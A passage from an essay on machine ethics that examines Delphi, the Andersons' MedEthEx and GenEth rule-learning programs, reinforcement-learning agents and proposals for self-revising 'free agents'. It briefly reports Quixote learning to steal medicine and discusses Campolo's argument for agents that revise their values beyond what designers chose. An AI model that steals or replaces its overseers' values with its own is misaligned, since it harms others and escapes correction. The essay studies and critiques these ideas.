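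A defender of learning could add the missing premise that machines ought to share our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they ask what justifies the premise, especially when those values include our prejudices. Training only on unprejudiced people doesn't solve the problem, because identifying them requires a moral standard. If that standard also comes from training data, the argument is circular.

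Jiang and colleagues can reply that Delphi only describes people's moral judgements. They released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people think, without necessarily endorsing it. Talat and colleagues answer that "it's wrong" is a prescription, whatever Delphi's builders intended. Much depends on how the output is used. Someone who reads Delphi's verdicts as predictions of how people would answer a survey isn't making a moral claim. But Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing program, and there they treated its predictions as a reason to prefer one sentence to another.

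Another reply is that judgements can be evidence about what is right without settling it. Jiang and colleagues trace their method to a 1951 proposal by Rawls to look for patterns in the moral judgements of many people. Rawls later held that principles must also correct the judgements, an idea known as reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi that similarly uses principles to correct judgements. It splits a query such as "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, adds verdicts from ten written principles such as "do not kill", and looks for the answer that leaves the fewest serious contradictions. The principles can therefore override a bad prediction, but people had to choose which principles to include.

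Kim and colleagues want moral judgements to rest entirely on principles, with learning supplying only facts. One of their principles says that a reason for acting must still make sense if everybody with the same reason acted the same way. For example, an ambulance driver might use the siren on every trip, emergency or not, because it gets her there sooner. If all ambulance drivers did this, other motorists might start ignoring sirens, and her reason would no longer make sense. Whether motorists would do so is a factual question, which a learning program could help to answer from surveys or traffic data. The care robot might tell a patient that her pill is a sweet because she will then swallow it. If every robot lied whenever lying worked, patients would presumably stop believing robots, so the plan fails the test. The plan might pass on a ward where nobody could remember the previous lie,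 and the designer would then need Kim and colleagues' separate principle of respect for autonomy to forbid it.

That principle handles risk poorly. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. They conclude that the driver must brake because not braking would be inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans. Braking is consistent with the following driver's plans, they argue, because it is possible that he will stop in time, "even if this is improbable". Braking may well be right here, but the same reasoning would apply if a rear-end crash were 99% likely, and a designer would want to know the odds before building that reasoning into a car.

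The objection applies to hand-assigned values too. The −5 for a missed dose records a designer's opinion, and no fact about the designer makes it correct. Kim and colleagues' principles also need a defence, which they leave mostly to other philosophers. Still, their objection shows that accuracy at predicting approval can't be the only test of a moral program. Jiang and colleagues would probably agree, since they want written principles to correct Delphi's biases.

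Learning from the verdicts of professional ethicists, as some programs do, helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues cite research in which ethicists' intuitions about cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as other people's. An ethicist can at least be expected to give a reason for her verdict that critics can examine, whereas a label such as "unacceptable" contains no reason.

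## Rule systems that revise themselves from human classifications

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, who created JEREMY with a co-author, have spent much of their careers trying to recover the rules behind ethicists' verdicts. According to Keats, in *Designing a Moral Machine*, Susan was wondering around the turn of the millennium whether anyone could rank competing moral obligations, and asked Michael, her husband, whether an algorithm might help. Their later programs take cases that ethicists have decided and search for a rule that would give the same decisions. When a new case doesn't fit the rule, the program revises it. The programs find rules that nobody wrote, but they don't work out their ethics on their own, because each revision begins with a person's verdict.

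### From weights to clauses

The Andersons' next program after JEREMY was W.D., named after W. D. Ross. It gave each of Ross's seven duties a weight and adjusted the weights to agree with an ethicist's verdicts. Anderson and colleagues came to think that weights could not express how the duties interact, so they changed the method for their next program, MedEthEx. It advises on one kind of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

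MedEthEx scores both options on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure, pain and irrational fears, and +1 otherwise. Trying again scores −1. The program represents each case by the differences between the two options' scores. It learned from four cases, whose verdicts came from a book by two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist. The last three columns show how much better or worse the preferred option scores on each duty.

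| What the patient refuses, and why | Preferred option | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
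| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, probably because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

No set of positive weights H, B and A gives the right verdict for both the first and third patients. The first verdict requires 3A to be greater than 4H + 4B. The third requires 2H + 2B to be greater than 2A, so 4H + 4B must be greater than 4A. Together they require 3A to be greater than 4A, which is impossible when A is positive. The weights fail because the ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as final, but the scale puts it only one point above a less autonomous one. A designer could fix this by scoring a fully autonomous refusal +8 instead of +2. Weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would then give the right answer in every case the program can represent, but she would have to notice the problem first.

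MedEthEx instead uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule that covers every approved example and none of the rejected ones. The program creates the rejected examples by swapping the two options in each approved case. It starts with a rule so loose that it ranks any option above any other, then tightens the rule until it excludes all the swapped cases. If the tighter rule also excludes an approved case, the program adds a separate clause to cover that case.

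The program derived four clauses from the four cases, and an option is preferable if it satisfies any one of them. One clause, for example, requires the option to be better at preventing harm by at least 1 and worse for autonomy by no more than 2. Together, the clauses amount to a sensible rule that nobody had given the program: the health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

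The scores allow 18 different cases, and the rule also covers the 14 that the program hadn't seen. The answers to 12 of these follow from the four training verdicts, assuming that doing better on a duty never makes an option worse. For instance, if a fully autonomous refusal should stand when the patient will probably die, it should also stand when less is at risk. The other two cases, both with some harm to prevent and no benefit at stake, required a guess. The four training cases settled so many others largely because whoever picked them chose cases near the boundaries.

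The Andersons later put a learned principle into a small humanoid robot that reminds people to take their medicine. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes how an overseer enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to develop, and the robot adjusts its scores as time passes. Because the scores change over time, the exact threshold affects when the robot acts. In MedEthEx's cases the two options always differ by 0, 2 or 4 on harm, so the ethicists' verdicts fit a clause that requires a difference of at least 2 as well as one that requires at least 1. If the harm of missing a heart drug grows steadily from 0 to 2 over four hours, and the difference between calling a nurse and not calling is twice the harm, a robot with a threshold of 1 calls after one hour and a robot with a threshold of 2 calls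 after two.

### Six cases about a driver

GenEth, the program that followed, starts without a list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, says which of two actions is better and names the features that matter. GenEth infers from the verdict whether there is a duty to increase or reduce each feature, and searches for a rule much as MedEthEx does. Anderson and Anderson (2014) illustrate this with six cases about whether a car should take control from its driver.

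In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist says the car should not take control. The two options score the same for avoiding a collision and for staying in lane, and differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy. GenEth derives the rule that an action is preferable unless it is worse for autonomy by more than 1. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of lane with nothing in the way, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. Taking over is better for staying in lane by 2 and worse for autonomy by 2, so the first rule wrongly rejects it. GenEth narrows the rule to actions that are no more than 1 worse on either feature, and adds a clause that accepts any action at least 1 better at staying in lane.

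The other four cases concern a driver speeding to a hospital, a driver speeding for no apparent reason, a bale of hay in the road with another car close behind, and a driver who hasn't begun to brake for a pedestrian. After all six, one action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions, where "better" means better by at least 1:

- It is better at staying in lane.
- It is better at preventing a collision.
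- It is better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 worse at preventing harm.
- It is no more than 1 worse at staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit or preventing harm.

In a new case, this rule can rank each of two actions above the other. Suppose the driver swerves over the line to miss a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control is better for staying in lane, so it is preferable by the first condition. Leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so it is preferable by the third. None of the six cases set staying in lane against anybody's safety, so they gave GenEth no basis for qualifying the first condition. One extra case would fix this gap if somebody thought to include it. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything and expect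 more cases to refine the rule.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules in four domains: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists answered multiple-choice questions about dilemmas, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with GenEth. Anderson and Anderson write that each domain had 28 questions, but 140 answers from five people would mean 28 questions in total.

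There are two reasons to discount the 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time; the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. GenEth had also trained on about 60% of the questions, leaving only 11 new ones, with 55 answers. If all 17 disagreements were on new questions, agreement on those would be 69%, though the true figure may well be higher. Still, at least three of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question. The result is decent evidence that ethicists agree about many such cases and that a short rule can express their agreement, but weaker evidence that the rule works on cases they haven't yet discussed.

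Anderson and Anderson think they could raise the figure by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That would probably work, but partly because it would direct the ethicists' attention to the features GenEth already uses. An ethicist who thought something else mattered would have less chance to show it.

### Two patients with the same scores

Suppose a care robot's designer describes each possible override of a patient's refusal by two numbers, its effect on her benefit and its effect on her autonomy, both compared with accepting the refusal. An ethicist labels an override that scores (+1, −1) "do not override" and one that scores (+2, −1) "override". From these labels, the program learns to override if the benefit is at least 2.

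A third patient then refuses on religious grounds. Overriding her refusal also scores (+2, −1), but the ethicist labels it "do not override". No rule that uses only these two numbers can match both labels, because it must give the same answer whenever the numbers are the same. Neither a better search algorithm nor more labels would fix this.

GenEth can detect this kind of contradiction. Anderson and Anderson reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way that the scores don't show. The ethicist has to supply this difference. Either one case has a feature that the other lacks, or a feature they share is present to a greater degree in one of them and its scale needs a wider range.

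She could add a feature for religious objections. She could also widen the scale for autonomy and score the third override −2, reasoning that the patient's decision was fully her own. MedEthEx handles the case of the man who refused the antibiotic in much the same way. Or she could decide that the third label was a mistake and drop it. All three repairs remove the contradiction, but they lead to different verdicts on other patients. Suppose two more patients refuse treatment, each with a benefit of +2 at stake. One isn't religious, but decided years ago, after careful thought, never to take this drug. The other gives a religious reason, but only because her family is pressuring her.

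| Repair | Considered refusal, not religious | Religious refusal under family pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature for religious objections | Override | Do not override |
| Score overriding a fully autonomous refusal −2 | Do not override | Override |
| Drop the third label | Override | Override |

The program could list these repairs, and its makers could tell it to choose the simplest. But the existing labels can't show which repair is right. To choose between the first two, somebody has to decide whether religious objections deserve special protection or only the protection due to any considered choice.

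If ethicists disagree about the third patient, the method can't learn from her case. Anderson and colleagues say that their system can learn a principle only as far as experts agree, and Anderson and Anderson add that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. That is a reasonable policy for a robot that can call a nurse, though it leaves the hardest cases to the nurse. Careless answers can also stop the method, because its rule must fit every label. Scores could still be fitted to the kidney survey if a respondent answered the same question differently on another day, but this search would stop until somebody resolved the conflict.

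The program cannot detect a wrong label unless it contradicts another label. Suppose the ethicist had wrongly labelled the second patient "do not override", and the program had never received the third case. It would have learned not to override any patient at these levels of benefit, and its rule would have matched every label it had.

### What tells a system that its rule was wrong

GenEth changed its first driving rule because the ethicist's second verdict contradicted it. Any system that revises its rules needs some signal of this kind to determine which rule to change.

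If people supply the signal for revising a rule, they are teaching the system by example, even if it writes the new rule itself. The system inherits the limits of their examples, as the driving rule did. When people disagree, it must side with some of them or stop. It also learns any mistake they all make. If the system supplies the signal, it must judge its old rule by some standard. It can revise that standard too, but only by using other standards, so the result depends on the values it started with.

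New facts can sometimes correct a robot's behavior without anyone relabeling anything. Suppose the 1950s hospital robot, which hid diagnoses to avoid frightening patients, discovers that patients who don't know what is wrong with them become more frightened than patients who do. Under its existing values, it should start telling them. A good deal of moral progress may have happened this way, so this exception is important. But the discovery could correct the robot only because its table already counted fear. If its makers had given fear a value of 0, the same evidence would have changed nothing.

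Consistency is another possible signal, and a program can check it without help. But cruel rules can also be consistent, and a contradiction shows only that something has to change, not which change to make. In the religious patient's case, there were at least three ways to resolve the contradiction.

Many systems that adapt their ethics still rely on people. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, object that systems such as GenEth cannot follow changes in a society's morals and would probably need new data and retraining. Their own learning agents share out electricity in a simulated neighbourhood. If an agent chooses how much to use and how much to buy, each from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours, it has about a million possible actions. Their algorithms therefore group similar situations and similar actions before learning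 which actions suit which situations. When the reward function changes, old actions bring lower rewards and the agents learn new ones. But the agents don't write the reward function, which contains the ethics, so someone must still notice that morals have changed and put the change into numbers. Retraining GenEth may also be easier than it sounds, since its driving rule needed only six cases.

Chaput and colleagues also describe a 2018 method by Wu and Lin that adjusts an agent's reward according to how far its behaviour differs from an average person's. That average reflects what people actually do, including driving too fast. Quixote, a system by the computer scientist Mark Riedl, learned from stories he crowdsourced about going to the pharmacy. Keats reports that it also worked out how to steal medicine when the need was urgent and it didn't have enough money, and compares this to the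 human ability to break rules for a higher purpose. It might equally show that Quixote hadn't learned that stealing is wrong, and somebody has to classify the theft to determine whether it was a moral insight or a malfunction.

A 2009 design by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee comes closer to supplying its own signal. Before acting, the agent searches its memory for a similar case, and looks for another action if the remembered one was unethical. If it finds no similar case, it acts, uses a neural network to evaluate the consequences and stores the result for next time. The stored cases are therefore only as reliable as the network's evaluations. If the network wrongly rates using 500 watt-hours during a shortage as ethical, the agent will use 500 again, and perhaps 600, depending on what its designers count as similar.

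The label-revising method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* looks only for labels that fit together, and the language model learned what fits from human writing. The signal therefore comes indirectly from people, although this method also seems to supply its own.

Claude revises its draft answers using Anthropic's constitution as a guide. When Anthropic replaced the constitution, the company had to judge for itself that the old one was inadequate. It could instead let a model propose amendments, but the model would assess the document using values partly learned from it. The model would therefore probably be better at finding unclear or contradictory passages than places where the authors' values were wrong.

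### An agent that revises its own values

The researcher Campolo, whose 2025 posts include "With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally", wants AI to reason about morality independently and is more hopeful about systems that supply their own signal. Campolo proposes building "free agents". A designer gives such an agent an initial evaluation, which determines how desirable it finds different states of the world. The agent learns to reason because reasoning is useful for many tasks, and then reasons about what is worth doing. Its conclusions can change the evaluation, so it may end up with values that its designer never chose. Campolo argues that a free agent built 500 years ago would have objected to witch-hunts if it had even a little moral understanding.

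To show that this needs nothing mysterious, Campolo describes a robot that follows programmed rules of action and separately stores beliefs about what is valuable. A monitor checks the robot's actions against these beliefs and replaces any rule that produces a conflicting action. In a deliberately silly example, the programmers make the robot believe that yellow is the most important colour, and it eventually chooses yellow shoes over red ones. A free agent would get its beliefs about value from learned reasoning, not from programmers. The error signal would then be a mismatch between the agent's conduct and its own beliefs, so much depends on how it reaches those beliefs.

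A hospital robot that starts out valuing only a tidy ward could reason without mistakes and conclude that the ward would be tidier with fewer patients. To conclude that the patients matter, it needs something that gives their suffering weight. Campolo suggests several things that might prompt moral thinking in an artificial agent, including empathy and the capacity for pleasure and pain. But an agent with empathy already treats other people's suffering as something to avoid, so a designer who builds in empathy has supplied a large part of the moral answer.

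One reader of the proposal objected similarly, calling the initial evaluation "extremely central" and suggesting that Campolo neglected it because every agent was supposed to end up in the same place. The reader's counterexample was sociopaths, who can be highly intelligent. The reader recalled stories of sociopaths who, when people tried to teach them to care about others, used the lessons to manipulate people more effectively.

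Campolo replied that some convergence was likely, but that nobody yet knew how much, and that the more convergence experiments showed, the less the initial evaluation would matter. This reply is fair because it makes the dispute testable. Researchers could start agents with very different evaluations, let them learn and reason, and see whether their values grow more alike. Today's language models would be poor subjects because they were trained on much of the same human writing and could agree for that reason alone. A later argument by Campolo doesn't settle the matter, since it assumes that agents with enough knowledge and reasoning will agree on the importance of reducing suffering.

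Another reader asked where a free agent would find evidence about moral values. Campolo answered that an agent with no direct access to moral truth might have to rely on human intuitions as the most reliable available. That may be wise, but the agent would then be learning from human judgements again.

The most practical version of the idea uses a language model. A person asks the model which loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) it should have been trained with to make its outputs more moral. The person then trains a new model with that loss function, and could repeat the process many times. The model's idea of "more moral" comes from its training text, but the person chooses to ask for morality. Someone who asked the same model for more profitable outputs would start a different series of revisions.

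In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky uses two imaginary calculators to explain what goes wrong if an agent's values have no fixed starting point. When somebody presses 2, + and 3, the first calculator works out what 2 + 3 is. The second works out what it will itself display after those keys are pressed. If it displays 7, then 7 is the correct answer, so it can never detect an error. An agent that counted any value as right because its own revisions had produced it could not detect an error either, and would have no reason to prefer one revision to another.

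Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator, except that they can't read their own question. That question includes how to keep their friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and a thousand other things. Moral arguments can change what people value, and even what they accept as a moral argument, but all of it "grows out of a particular starting point". This leaves room for a lot of revision. Someone who begins by caring only about her own village can come to care about strangers when she learns that they suffer in the same way, but only if she already cared about suffering.

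One reader warned against refusing to consider the arguments of people whose morals seem repugnant, since a person from 1800 might have dismissed every argument against slavery on those grounds. Another reader, the philosopher Toby Ord, asked what determines each person's question, and whether someone whose preferences later change was mistaken before or simply meant something different by "should". Both are serious problems for anyone who has to choose an agent's starting values, but neither suggests that the agent could do without those values.

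### Arguing with a rule

Learned rules and networks both depend on human verdicts, but a rule that people can read makes a decision easier to dispute. Anderson and Anderson point out that a robot can identify the clause that led to its choice, and then the cases from which it learned the clause. Suppose the care robot follows MedEthEx's rule and calls a nurse because a patient has refused her heart drug. If she asks why, the robot can answer that missing the drug could harm her and that her decision didn't seem fully autonomous, and can mention the man who had convinced himself that he didn't have cancer. She can reply that she has read the leaflet, understands the risk and isn't in denial. She is then disputing a single score, which the nurse can check by talking to her. She would have much less to argue with if a network had reported only that it was 83% confident a nurse should come.

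Other people can object to the rule before the robot acts. A reader can find the problem with the swerving driver by reading the five conditions, without a car or a simulator. Finding the same problem in a network would require testing it on the right case, and people who hadn't thought to include that case in the training might not think to test it either. GenEth also draws a graph that links each case to its features, duties and clauses, and can suggest what kind of case might refine the rule.

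The Andersons chose inductive logic programming partly because it works well with small collections of verdicts. Cases on which ethicists agree are scarce, and six of them would have been too few to train Delphi. But when a system learns from so few cases, one badly chosen case can shape an entire clause.

People can read the rule more easily than they can check the scores that go into it. MedEthEx gives a long-standing religious refusal the highest score for autonomy. Someone who thinks that a belief instilled in childhood is a kind of outside pressure would score it lower, and the health worker would then have to try again under the rule. The rule may also become too long to understand. Chaput and colleagues note that people can understand a rule of GenEth's kind only if it doesn't have too many terms and the terms are clear. Six cases about driving produced five conditions. If McDowell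 was right that there is always another exception to a mechanical rule, a rule for all of a robot's conduct would keep growing, and after a few thousand clauses most patients would need expert help to challenge it.
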